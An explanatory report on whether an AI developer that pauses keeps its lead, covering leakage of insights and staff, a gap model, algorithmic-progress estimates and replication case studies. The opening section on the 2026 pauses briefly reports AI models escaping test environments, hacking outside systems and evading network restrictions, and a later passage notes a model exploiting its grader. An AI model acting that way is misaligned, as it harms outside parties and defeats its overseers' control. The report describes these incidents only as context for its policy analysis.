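# Leakage of know-how, staff and research insights during a deliberate slowdown in AI development

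## What a pause tries to preserve, and what secured weights leave exposed

A pause in AI development is a deliberate halt or slowdown of some of the work that produces more capable AI systems. A single developer can pause, several can agree to pause together, or a government can order a pause. People who favour pausing usually want time for safety work, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or securing the computers on which it trains. The main practical objection is that competitors may keep working. If they do, they gain on the paused developer every week, and they may gain faster by learning the methods behind its models. Those methods can spread when researchers change employers, publish papers or talk to friends at other companies. Competitors can also buy access to a released product and study how it behaves.

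A developer that pauses wants to keep its lead over its followers, the developers behind it that keep working during the pause. The lead is the time a follower would need, working at the leader's normal pace, to reach the leader's present capability. If a follower's best model in October is as good as the leader's was in April, the lead is six months. A leader with that much time can hope to lock away its trained models, stop for a while to finish its safety work, and resume still in front. Whether that hope is realistic depends on what besides its models put the developer ahead.

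### What stops and what keeps running

Developers train a large model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Later stages adjust the result, often by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens behaviour that earned a high score. Alongside these training runs, the same company conducts small experiments, evaluates unfinished models, does safety research and serves finished models to customers. A pause could in principle stop all of this work, but the pauses of 2026 stopped only part of it.

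OpenAI's first pause followed an incident in July, when its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Safety and alignment work had priority in moving to the newly secured machines. A companion statement, OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, says "This is not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products."

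OpenAI had a second reason for the August slowdown. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, a model then in development, might have critical cyberattack abilities. OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, required it to slow work on Astra until it had adequate safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large RL run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. It released Astra on 3 September.

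Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, slowed down over the same weeks. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company then suspended external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. The company also stopped using its higher-risk RL environments (the sets of tasks and scoring rules in which a model practises) on those models for several weeks. By 31 August most RL had resumed, though some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better monitoring tool. Anthropic had already frozen all changes to its production RL environments for about a month in April, after flawed environments began arriving faster than its reviewers could vet them.

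OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training exercise got around its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and then, in a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, suspended "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, where inference means running a trained model. OpenAI planned to keep the suspension in place until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own defences to look for others. The suspension ended on 1 October, after eleven days by the company's count, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not announce the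 resumption until 23 October.

These episodes provide little evidence about whether a lead survives a long pause, because the stoppages lasted days or weeks and their stated purpose was to repair security and monitoring. They do show what a pause looks like in practice. In August, OpenAI's research staff stayed at work and its products stayed on sale, so know-how could still leave the company by almost all the usual routes.

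### Who can call a pause

Each of these pauses was a single company's decision. When OpenAI slowed Astra's release, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic distinguishes this kind of pacing, in which a company puts safety ahead of speed, from pacing across the whole field, which needs coordination between government and industry and a way for outsiders to verify it.

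Many people in the industry want the second kind. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories say that competitive pressure prevents any laboratory from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, opposes a pause out of a similar fear. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said in September, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

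Both positions assume that whoever pauses alone gives up the lead. That is certainly true if the pause is long enough. How long that takes depends on how fast followers progress on their own and how much they can learn from the developer that has paused.

### Model weights and algorithmic insights

A developer has to protect both its model weights and its algorithmic insights, which are less tangible. Model weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model, and whoever holds the file can run the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines algorithmic insights as the new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The definition covers both the idea and its practical implementation. It excludes compute (the computing power used to train,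 test and run models), raw data, the weights themselves and anything already public, unless a company has built the public idea into a proprietary implementation.

Such insights account for a good deal of progress. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to bring a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months because algorithms improved, which is roughly a threefold gain each year from the same chips. Training compute for the most advanced models grew faster, at about fivefold a year according to figures cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, so a leader's advantage rarely rests on insights alone.

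Research insights fall into three groups, according to the stage at which a developer applies them. Training-time insights improve a model before and during its main training, such as a new architecture (the model's basic design), a better way to clean data, or a scaling law, which predicts how performance grows with the size of a training run. These have historically delivered large and durable gains, and many people in a research team usually need to know them. Post-training insights improve a model that already exists, typically at low cost. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training moves the model towards the answers they prefer. Inference insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable in use, for instance by storing its numbers at lower precision or by giving it software that lets it carry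 out long tasks.

How easily an insight leaks depends on its size, how many employees need it to do their jobs, and where it is held. A tuning trick may fit into a few sentences of conversation, while a complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. An insight may be in source code, a design document, a slide for executives, or only in the heads of the people who worked it out, and each of these can leak in a different way. Often it is in several of them at once. If a training recipe exists as code, as internal documentation and as its developers' knowledge, it can leak through any of the three, and securing the code repository doesn't stop developers from describing the recipe in conversation.

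The remaining property that affects leakage itself is observability, or whether outsiders can detect the insight from how a product behaves. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace, but anyone who used a reasoning model could see the general idea, which is to work through a problem step by step before answering.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add two properties that affect how useful an insight is to a rival more than how exposed it is. Transferability is how easily the insight carries over to other models, chips or tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable before a better method supersedes it or someone else discovers it independently. Shelf life matters a great deal to a developer considering a pause. If competitors would find a method themselves within weeks, even perfect secrecy preserves the advantage only for those weeks, whereas a method that would otherwise stay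 exclusive for two years is worth guarding through a six-month pause.

The RAND study finds no strong link between how strategically valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Its standard example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The mechanism is compact enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

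### Why protecting one asset does not protect the other

Weights suit conventional security because they are discrete files in known places. A company can keep them only on guarded servers, never on laptops, which removes whole categories of attack. Insights can't be restricted in the same way, because researchers need them to do their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat protecting insights as an addition to weight security, and they accept that a company might reasonably guard its weights to a much higher standard than its insights. If a developer did this and then paused, its existing models would be secure, but much of its knowledge of how to build the next ones would remain exposed.

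Weights and research insights also give a rival different things. A rival that steals weights can immediately run and adapt the model without doing its own research, but it has only one model, which will become outdated. An insight gives a rival the ability to build models and can improve every later generation of them. If a competitor had obtained the core techniques of reinforcement learning from human feedback before they were published, it would not have had a finished product, but it could have made every language model it trained from then on markedly more usable. The distinction is not complete, because a rival can also learn something from stolen weights about the methods that produced them.

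However, a leaked insight is of little use to someone who lacks the compute, data and skilled engineers to act on it. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips on which developers train most AI models, to train Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Good methods can partly make up for fewer resources. The V3 and R1 models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, rivalled leading American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the compute. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, but that figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. The need for resources thus keeps most of the world from exploiting a leaked insight, but it gives a paused leader much less protection against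 its closest followers, which already have large clusters and experienced staff.

The likelihood of such leaks is less certain. The RAND study rests on a literature review and the judgment of 20 specialists consulted around a workshop in May 2025. These experts ranked human channels as the greatest concern, above all employees who let something slip in casual conversation or a conference talk. They also judged that even an amateur working alone for several days with up to $1,000 could exploit some weaknesses, including the knowledge of former employees. These ratings describe what is feasible, and the study does not measure how often leaks occur or estimate the damage from any particular loss. It also focuses mainly on spies and thieves, although a follower can gain a great deal from a paused leader without stealing anything, by hiring a researcher who has grown tired of waiting.

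A developer could therefore stop its largest training runs and keep all its weights secure while its competitors went on learning how it had got ahead. Securing the weights may not be enough to preserve its lead.

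## How a lead shrinks while one developer stands still

Secrecy can slow what a follower learns from a paused leader, but not the follower's own research, so the value of secrecy depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from the leader. We made a small model to illustrate how large the effect can be, using round numbers and not fitting it to data.

### A model of a paused lead

Let g be the lead, measured in months of the leader's normal progress. While both developers work, the leader moves forward by one month per month. The follower moves forward by s months per month through its own research, where s is less than 1. It also learns from the leader and in this way closes a share k of the gap each month, which is the leak rate. The gap therefore changes at the rate

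dg/dt = (1 − s) − k·g

If the gap holds steady at g0, the right-hand side is zero, so k = (1 − s)/g0. For example, a follower that stays six months behind while managing only 70% of the leader's pace by itself must be getting the other 30% from the leader. Its leak rate is 0.3/6, or 5% of the gap per month.

When the leader pauses, its own month of progress per month drops out of the equation:

dg/dt = −s − k·g

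Solving this gives the time T after which the lead is gone:

T = (1/k)·ln(1 + k·g0/s)

If the leak rate stays the same, the lead at first shrinks by one month per month, whatever the value of s. This is because the follower had been matching the leader's pace through some mixture of research and learning, and it continues at that pace. The lead then shrinks more slowly as the follower catches up and has less left to learn.

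The table gives T for two followers that both trail by six months when the pause begins. The self-reliant one has s = 0.7. The dependent one has s = 0.2, which implies a leak rate of about 13% of the gap per month. Any change in the leak rate takes effect on the first day of the pause.

| Follower | Leak rate unchanged | Leak rate halved | No leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reliant (s = 0.7) | 7.1 months | 7.8 months | 8.6 months |
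| Dependent (s = 0.2) | 12.1 months | 16.5 months | 30 months |

Secrecy causes a long delay only for a follower that depends on the leader's know-how. Perfect secrecy delays the self-reliant follower by about six weeks and the dependent one by about 18 months. Halving the leak rate achieves only 4.4 of those 18 months, because the dependent follower at first still learns twice as much from the leader as it discovers for itself.

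A developer can't tell which kind of follower it faces from the size of its lead, because both kinds trail by a steady six months before the pause. The developer would need to know how the follower makes progress.

The differences are smaller in a short pause. After three months with leaks unchanged, the leader would still be 3.2 months ahead of the self-reliant follower and 3.5 months ahead of the dependent one. With no leaks, those leads would be 3.9 and 5.4 months.

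### What the model leaves out

In the equations, the leader's progress stops completely, but much research continued during the pauses of 2026. If the leader continues at a reduced pace p, the gap changes at a rate of p − s − k·g. If it worked at half its normal speed, its lead over the dependent follower would settle at a little over two months, but it would lose its lead over the self-reliant follower after about 18 months.

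The model also holds s and k constant. In a real pause, researchers with less to do might leave for the follower, which would raise the leak rate. Investors might also move their money to the follower, which would raise s. A leader that stopped releasing products might lower the leak rate. There may also be several followers that learn from one another, in which case the size of the lead depends on the closest one.

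A more serious simplification is that k combines copying with easier rediscovery. In copying, the follower obtains the method itself, for instance from a former employee. In rediscovery, the follower knows only that the leader has succeeded, but can use that to decide where to concentrate its effort and which doubts to ignore. A developer can restrict copying, but it can't easily hide that a product on sale does something new. Even very strict secrecy would leave part of the leak rate in place, so the last column of the table is an upper limit.

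Finally, leaks can close the whole gap in this model. But a researcher can take a training method to a new employer, not a data centre. To the extent that the leader is ahead because it has more compute, leaks will close the gap more slowly than they do in the model.

### How much of a lead is know-how

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the contributions of compute and know-how. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted this regression:

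ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79·log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Here y is the model's score as a fraction, so the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, which roughly doubles the odds. The period effect captures improvements that reached the whole field. The developer effect captures any advantage that one company shows across its models, the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder captures whatever is specific to a single model.

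Dividing each effect by 0.79 and raising ten to the result converts it to a multiple of compute. Microsoft's developer effect of 1.407 becomes a factor of about 60, meaning that its models scored as well as models from small developers that had used about 60 times the compute. DeepSeek's factor was 2.3.

Compute accounted for 77% of the best model's performance in the first period of the data and 88% in the last. Between those periods, the best model's training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold, while improvements shared by the whole field were worth a factor of only 7.5. The extra compute was enough to explain the entire rise in the top score.

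Below the frontier, know-how mattered much more. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. Some developers of smaller models were up to 61 times more compute-efficient than others. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. Even after allowing for release date, a developer's models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as compute-efficient as its models at the 10th. This suggests that a company's advantage isn't a single recipe that a departing employee could take. Some of the spread probably comes from specialisation, and some from the unpredictable results of individual training runs.

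The frontier result describes how the best models improved over about two years, whereas a lead is a difference between two developers at the same moment. The result therefore doesn't show that a leader's advantage over its closest rival is 88% compute. If both have clusters of similar size, compute can't explain why one is ahead. The regression provides little information about such pairs, because its estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are so imprecise that none of the three differs significantly from a small developer.

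The comparison may also exaggerate the role of compute because it starts with Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. Compute at the frontier therefore probably grew by much less than 5,000-fold.

The data also end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models, compute remained the largest factor at the frontier but mattered less. The compute figures for large proprietary models are outside estimates, though the main pattern held without them. On a mathematics test, compute's share of top performance stayed at about three quarters and company know-how counted for somewhat more.

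Another method gives know-how a larger role even at the frontier. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, on which the leading models gained about 0.55 units a year. They estimated that with training compute held fixed, better algorithms and data would have delivered about 0.3 of those units, slightly more than half, though the figure could be as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.5. The evidence is consistent with a lead that rests mostly on compute or mostly on know-how.

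### Whether copying can make up for less compute

The case that know-how is not enough is stronger for followers with much less compute than the leader. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, argues that copying the leaders' methods probably can't make up for having a tenth of their compute. A gap that large is realistic, since in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

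The essay's central point is that copying helps a follower catch up only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Large laboratories also read smaller ones' papers and hire their researchers. If both sides adopt the same technique, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold.

Copying also takes time. A follower that learned a method on the day of a product's release would still have to train a new model with it, which might take three months, and the leader would gain further ground in that time. The follower must also run experiments to find out what works, and MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend far more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, may help more, but the author guesses that it would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it. The author says the evidence for all of this is limited.

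A pause removes part of this protection. A leader that has stopped training can still read its followers' papers, but it can't use what it learns to build a better model until it resumes. It also gains no ground while a follower spends three months on a new training run. Followers still need to run experiments, but catching up with a paused leader is easier than keeping up with a moving frontier, which is the case Epoch AI was considering.

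### How quickly a fixed target gets cheaper

Algorithmic progress steadily cuts the training compute needed for a given capability, and the faster it does so, the easier it becomes to catch up with a developer that is standing still. Published estimates of the reduction range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold per year.

The lowest estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the eight-month halving time mentioned earlier. The paper covers only pretraining, from 2012 to 2023. It found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up in that period, although its data would not have revealed a modest one.

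Ho and colleagues estimated about 6 times a year. They first used three generations of Meta's Llama models to measure how much capability rises with compute when the training recipe stays the same. They then attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better recipes. The result depends heavily on which Llama family they use for the first measurement. It is 5 times a year with the original Llama, 4 with Llama 2 and 20 with Llama 3.1.

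The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For each of a series of capability levels, the paper fits a line through the models that set a new record for reaching that level with the least training compute. The median slope implies that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year. An average weighted towards levels with more data gave a factor of about 60, and individual levels ranged from about 2 to about 30,000.

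The last column of the following table is calculated from these rates. It shows how soon a follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute could match a leader that stands still.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | What it covers | Time until a tenth suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | about 3× | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues | about 6× | Leading models, distilled ones excluded | 15 months |
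| MIRI, median | 16× | Catch-up, 2023–2025, distilled models included | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | about 60× | Catch-up, 2023–2025, distilled models included | 7 months |

The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. MIRI's figures describe catch-up, or how soon other models reach a capability that some model already has. The first two studies are closer to measuring how far better methods advance the frontier. Catch-up can be faster because later developers can train on an existing model's outputs and know from the start that the goal is achievable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* calls the second advantage a "fast-follower or proof-of-concept effect". The leak rate k includes this easier rediscovery. The catch-up rate is more relevant to a pause because the paused leader's capabilities stay fixed while others approach them.

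However, the catch-up figures are probably too high. Readers of the original post pointed out that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the tests, and that reasoning models use extra compute when they answer, which training compute figures don't include. The author's overall estimate was 20 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between 2 and 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which compares these and other studies, estimates about 10 times a year, with a range from 2 to 50. These ranges are so wide that the studies hardly contradict one another.

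Not all of this progress is algorithmic in the ordinary sense, and Epoch AI suspects that most of it may come from better training data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay revised in February 2026, estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have probably yielded less than a tenfold gain in total, excluding the transformer itself and its correct tuning. Its author, who has no experience of training language models, checks this estimate against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 at about one six-hundredth of the cost. He roughly breaks the saving down into factors of 8 from better data, 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from engineering optimisations.

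Data is harder to leak than ideas because a researcher can remember how a company filters its training text, but not the text itself. A company whose advantage lies in expensive proprietary data can guard much of that data the way it guards model weights.

### Followers rich and poor in compute

A leaked method is usually worth more to a follower with a large cluster. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that earlier work had estimated for 2012 to 2023. On small models, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest appeared to come from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and from a better balance between model size and training data. The benefits of both changes grow with scale. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM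 to reach a modest performance target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. But the experiments were tiny by current standards, so the conclusion about large models relies on a long extrapolation.

A follower with plenty of compute can thus use almost anything it learns, and can test it quickly. Whether secrecy holds it back depends on how strong its own research is. If it is nearly as inventive as the leader, it resembles the self-reliant follower in the model, and keeping the leader's know-how secret delays it by a few weeks. If it has the chips but weaker methods, it lacks know-how, so a paused leader has the most to gain from secrecy and the most to lose if a few well-informed researchers leave. Epoch AI considers xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 probably inefficient for the compute that went into them, which suggests that such followers exist.

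A follower with little compute can do less with what it learns. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) distinguishes advances that help at any scale from those that pay off only with large amounts of compute. In the paper's tests on a small model, three advances of the first kind together gave the equivalent of 3.5 times more compute. Advances of the second kind, especially the transformer, can give gains of 10 to 50 times or more, but only to developers with enough compute to use them. They are also hard to recognise in small experiments. Multi-query attention, a memory-saving technique, showed little benefit when researchers introduced it in 2019 and became important only as models grew. A follower with little compute that hears about such a method may not be able to confirm that it works, let alone benefit from it.

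Over a long pause, though, a follower with little compute still catches up, because the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. On the estimates in the table, it would take between seven months and two years to overcome a tenfold disadvantage in compute against a leader that has stopped completely. Those rates come from years in which the leading developers kept producing new models for others to learn from, so progress might slow if the leader both stopped and kept its know-how secret. The number of potential followers also grows as the compute requirement falls. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites the same range, a 3- to 60-fold reduction in required compute each year, and warns that developers may eventually be able to train dangerous models on small clusters nobody monitors.

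A poorly funded follower's late arrival matters more for some capabilities than for others. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that on any measure with a ceiling, such as a test scored out of 100, a developer with a fixed budget eventually performs almost as well as one whose spending keeps growing. On many measures without a ceiling, such as the length of task a model can complete, the bigger spender stays ahead. A leader that resumes with a much larger cluster could therefore regain its advantage in long and difficult work. But if it had paused over a capability that is dangerous as soon as a model has it reliably, regaining that advantage would not help once a follower's model had the capability too.

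## How quickly rivals have reproduced new AI methods

The leak rate is hard to observe directly, because followers seldom disclose which of their ideas came from the leader. It is easier to measure how long a rival took to match a new system after its developer announced it. In the three cases below, rivals took between four months and two years. The slowest had the most published information to work from, but they needed far more compute than they could easily get.

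### GPT-3 and OPT-175B

In May 2020, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights). The paper described the model's design and main training settings, but OpenAI kept the weights and training software private and let outsiders use the model only through an online service. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier traced the efforts to match GPT-3. The first successful deliberate replication was Meta's OPT-175B, in May 2022, which Cottier counts as a delay of 23 months. Meta gave the weights of the full-sized model only to researchers who applied.

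Missing ideas caused little of this delay. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that they took most of their settings from the GPT-3 paper, and the starting values of the weights from Megatron-LM, free training software from the chipmaker Nvidia. Their difficulty was keeping a very large training run going. Over about two months on 992 GPUs, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. When the model's prediction error shot up, as it did several times, the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy and continued with smaller adjustments to the weights. They also tried a different optimisation method mid-run, but switched back when progress stalled. The finished model roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 language tasks and did worse on three.

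Cottier ranks access to compute as the main obstacle to building models like GPT-3, followed by engineering expertise. Training data was cheap by comparison, and most of the necessary insights became public. He estimates the resources used for the two models as follows.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including trials and failures | $49 million | $6 million |
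| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

These figures are rough, and GPT-3's total cost could be anywhere from $15 million to $130 million. Much of Meta's saving came from better chips, since the GPUs it used were up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. An imitator could therefore cut its costs a great deal by waiting for better chips.

Expertise and compute can partly replace each other. Rethink Priorities estimates that with a total compute budget of about $2 million, only the three to seven strongest laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 by 2022. With about $10 million, four people with two years' combined experience of training large language models could have done it, because the larger budget would have covered more failed attempts. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 with donated compute but got only as far as a model with 20 billion parameters.

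The best-equipped rival, Google's AI research company DeepMind, was much faster. It finished training a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips, but in Cottier's judgment they had not fully grasped how useful such a model would be, or how predictably language models improve with scale. He thinks publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up imitation more than any other factor, including donated compute and free software. He estimates that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor its earlier research on scaling, another developer would have made one of the two discoveries about six months later, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months.

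For OpenAI's strongest followers, then, proof that the approach worked may have been most of what they needed.

### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

Groups trying to reproduce AlphaFold 2 had much less information to work from. AlphaFold 2 is DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. At the end of 2020 it won CASP14, a competition to predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. DeepMind described the system only in outline until it published the full method on 15 July 2021. On the same day, about seven months after CASP14, a group led from the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, which came fairly close to AlphaFold 2's performance.

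According to Epoch AI, the academics who built RoseTTAFold knew that AlphaFold 2 used the transformer's attention mechanism to compare the sequences of related proteins. They also knew that a single trained system produced the structure, with a component designed to handle rotated molecules consistently. They didn't know the specific architecture, the loss functions (the formulas that measure error during training) or the training techniques. On a measure of how well predicted shapes match real ones, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on the CASP14 proteins and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. Epoch AI estimated these scores from a chart.

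The missing details probably account for part of that gap, although the two systems also differed in training compute. Training RoseTTAFold took about 1.4 × 10^21 arithmetic operations, roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate for AlphaFold 2. A university group could manage this with 64 GPUs in four weeks, whereas OPT-175B needed nearly a thousand newer chips. RoseTTAFold's low compute requirement helps explain why academics working from an outline were faster than Meta was with a detailed paper.

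Nobody knows how long the remaining 10 points would have taken without DeepMind's paper. A paused developer that kept its full method secret might hold on to that last part of its advantage for longer, but it could lose most of its advantage within months of a talk describing the general design.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. It announced that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to work through problems at length, and that results improved with more training and with more time to think. OpenAI did not publish the training recipe, and it showed users only summaries of the model's reasoning. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, about four months later. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems and o1 solved 79.2%. On the 2025 edition, R1 solved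 75% and o1 solved 80%.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, describes a fairly simple method. DeepSeek started from the base version of V3, its latest large language model, and had it write 16 answers to each problem. A program checked whether the final answers were correct and in the right format. Training then made the model more likely to give the answers that scored above their group's average and less likely to give the rest. This raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9% without any human-written examples of reasoning. DeepSeek added more training stages, mainly to make the reasoning readable and the model more useful for general tasks.

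DeepSeek found this method after several failed attempts. It tried to reward each step of the reasoning separately, but steps were hard to define and grade, and the model learned to exploit the grader. It also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many continuations and had worked well in DeepMind's Go-playing programs. Text offers far more possible continuations than a board game, and DeepSeek struggled to train a second model to judge which were promising. Early experiments with small base models also failed because the answers grew longer and more repetitive without becoming more accurate. The method started to work only when DeepSeek moved to larger models.

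Someone who already knew which approaches would fail could have saved DeepSeek much of this effort. OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained o1, so its researchers might have pointed DeepSeek to a different method. But knowing what fails helps any follower, and publications about successful models often leave it out. DeepSeek did publish its failures, along with R1's weights. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that the company gave more detail about training than is usual, though it withheld the training data.

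R1 probably also took much less compute to train than o1. Epoch AI estimates about 4 × 10^24 operations for R1 and, speculatively, 4 × 10^25 for o1. This tenfold difference is uncertain mainly because the o1 figure assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and spent relatively little compute on the reasoning stage. The DeepSeek estimate is better supported. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculated from V3's published size that its training should have taken 2.9 × 10^24 operations, or about 2.5 million GPU-hours, which is close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek had reported.

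It is also unclear how much DeepSeek learned from OpenAI. DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1 in 2024, before o1 appeared, as part of its work on mathematical reasoning. V3's training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI models, which DeepSeek says it did not add deliberately. To check whether its method depended on such material, the company applied it to a small mathematics model released in August 2024, before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for a version of the same model tuned to follow instructions without DeepSeek's method. This suggests that a model can develop some reasoning skill without training on o1's outputs, but DeepSeek might not have tried the method as soon, or put as much compute into it, if o1 had never appeared.

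### Current estimates of the lag

More general estimates compare the best models in one group with the best in another. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the most capable models by about three months on average up to October 2025 and have trailed them by about four months since January 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

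Chinese developers produce many of the leading open-weight models, so these figures overlap with estimates of the gap between the United States and China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, estimated the American lead as "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain. It argued that the United States and its allies might be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. To do so, they would have to stop chip smuggling, cut off Chinese companies' access to restricted chips in foreign data centres, and curb the distillation of American models. In the paper's favourable scenario, China would not match the major American advances of 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

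Anthropic's case rests largely on compute. It cites a forecast that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also argues that a compute advantage leads to an advantage in methods, because developers with more chips can run more experiments. Some Chinese executives share the concern, and Tang Jie, who heads Zhipu AI, has said that the gap may be widening. But the figure of 12 to 24 months is a conditional forecast by a company that competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter controls. The forecast also assumes that American companies do not pause.

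Given a lag of three to seven months, a developer that paused for half a year would probably give well-equipped rivals time to reproduce many of the methods already visible in its products.

### Why a lag does not measure leakage

These intervals don't measure how fast know-how leaks, because two followers can trail by the same amount even if one copies much more than the other. A lag also reflects differences in compute and several other factors that have little to do with leaks.

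Some of rivals' progress after GPT-3 came from independent discovery rather than from what OpenAI had published. Cottier's estimate implies that if OpenAI had kept GPT-3 secret, the next similar discovery would have come about six months later.

The lag also depends on how soon a follower decides to try. Cottier estimates that Meta's replication took 78 days from the start of the project to a trained model, so most of the 23-month lag had passed before the project began. Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3, while DeepMind took seven, and he attributes the difference mainly to how much attention each had been paying to larger language models. A follower that has watched a leader closely could begin as soon as the leader pauses.

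Developers also hold back finished models, which makes publication dates misleading. OpenAI probably finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before publishing it. Rethink Priorities estimates that four of those months were avoidable delay, apparently in part because OpenAI wanted to slow the spread of a powerful model. DeepMind finished training Gopher about 14 months after OpenAI finished training GPT-3, twice the lag counted from GPT-3's publication. DeepMind then delayed its paper on Gopher by about nine months, and the public did not learn of the model until December 2021.

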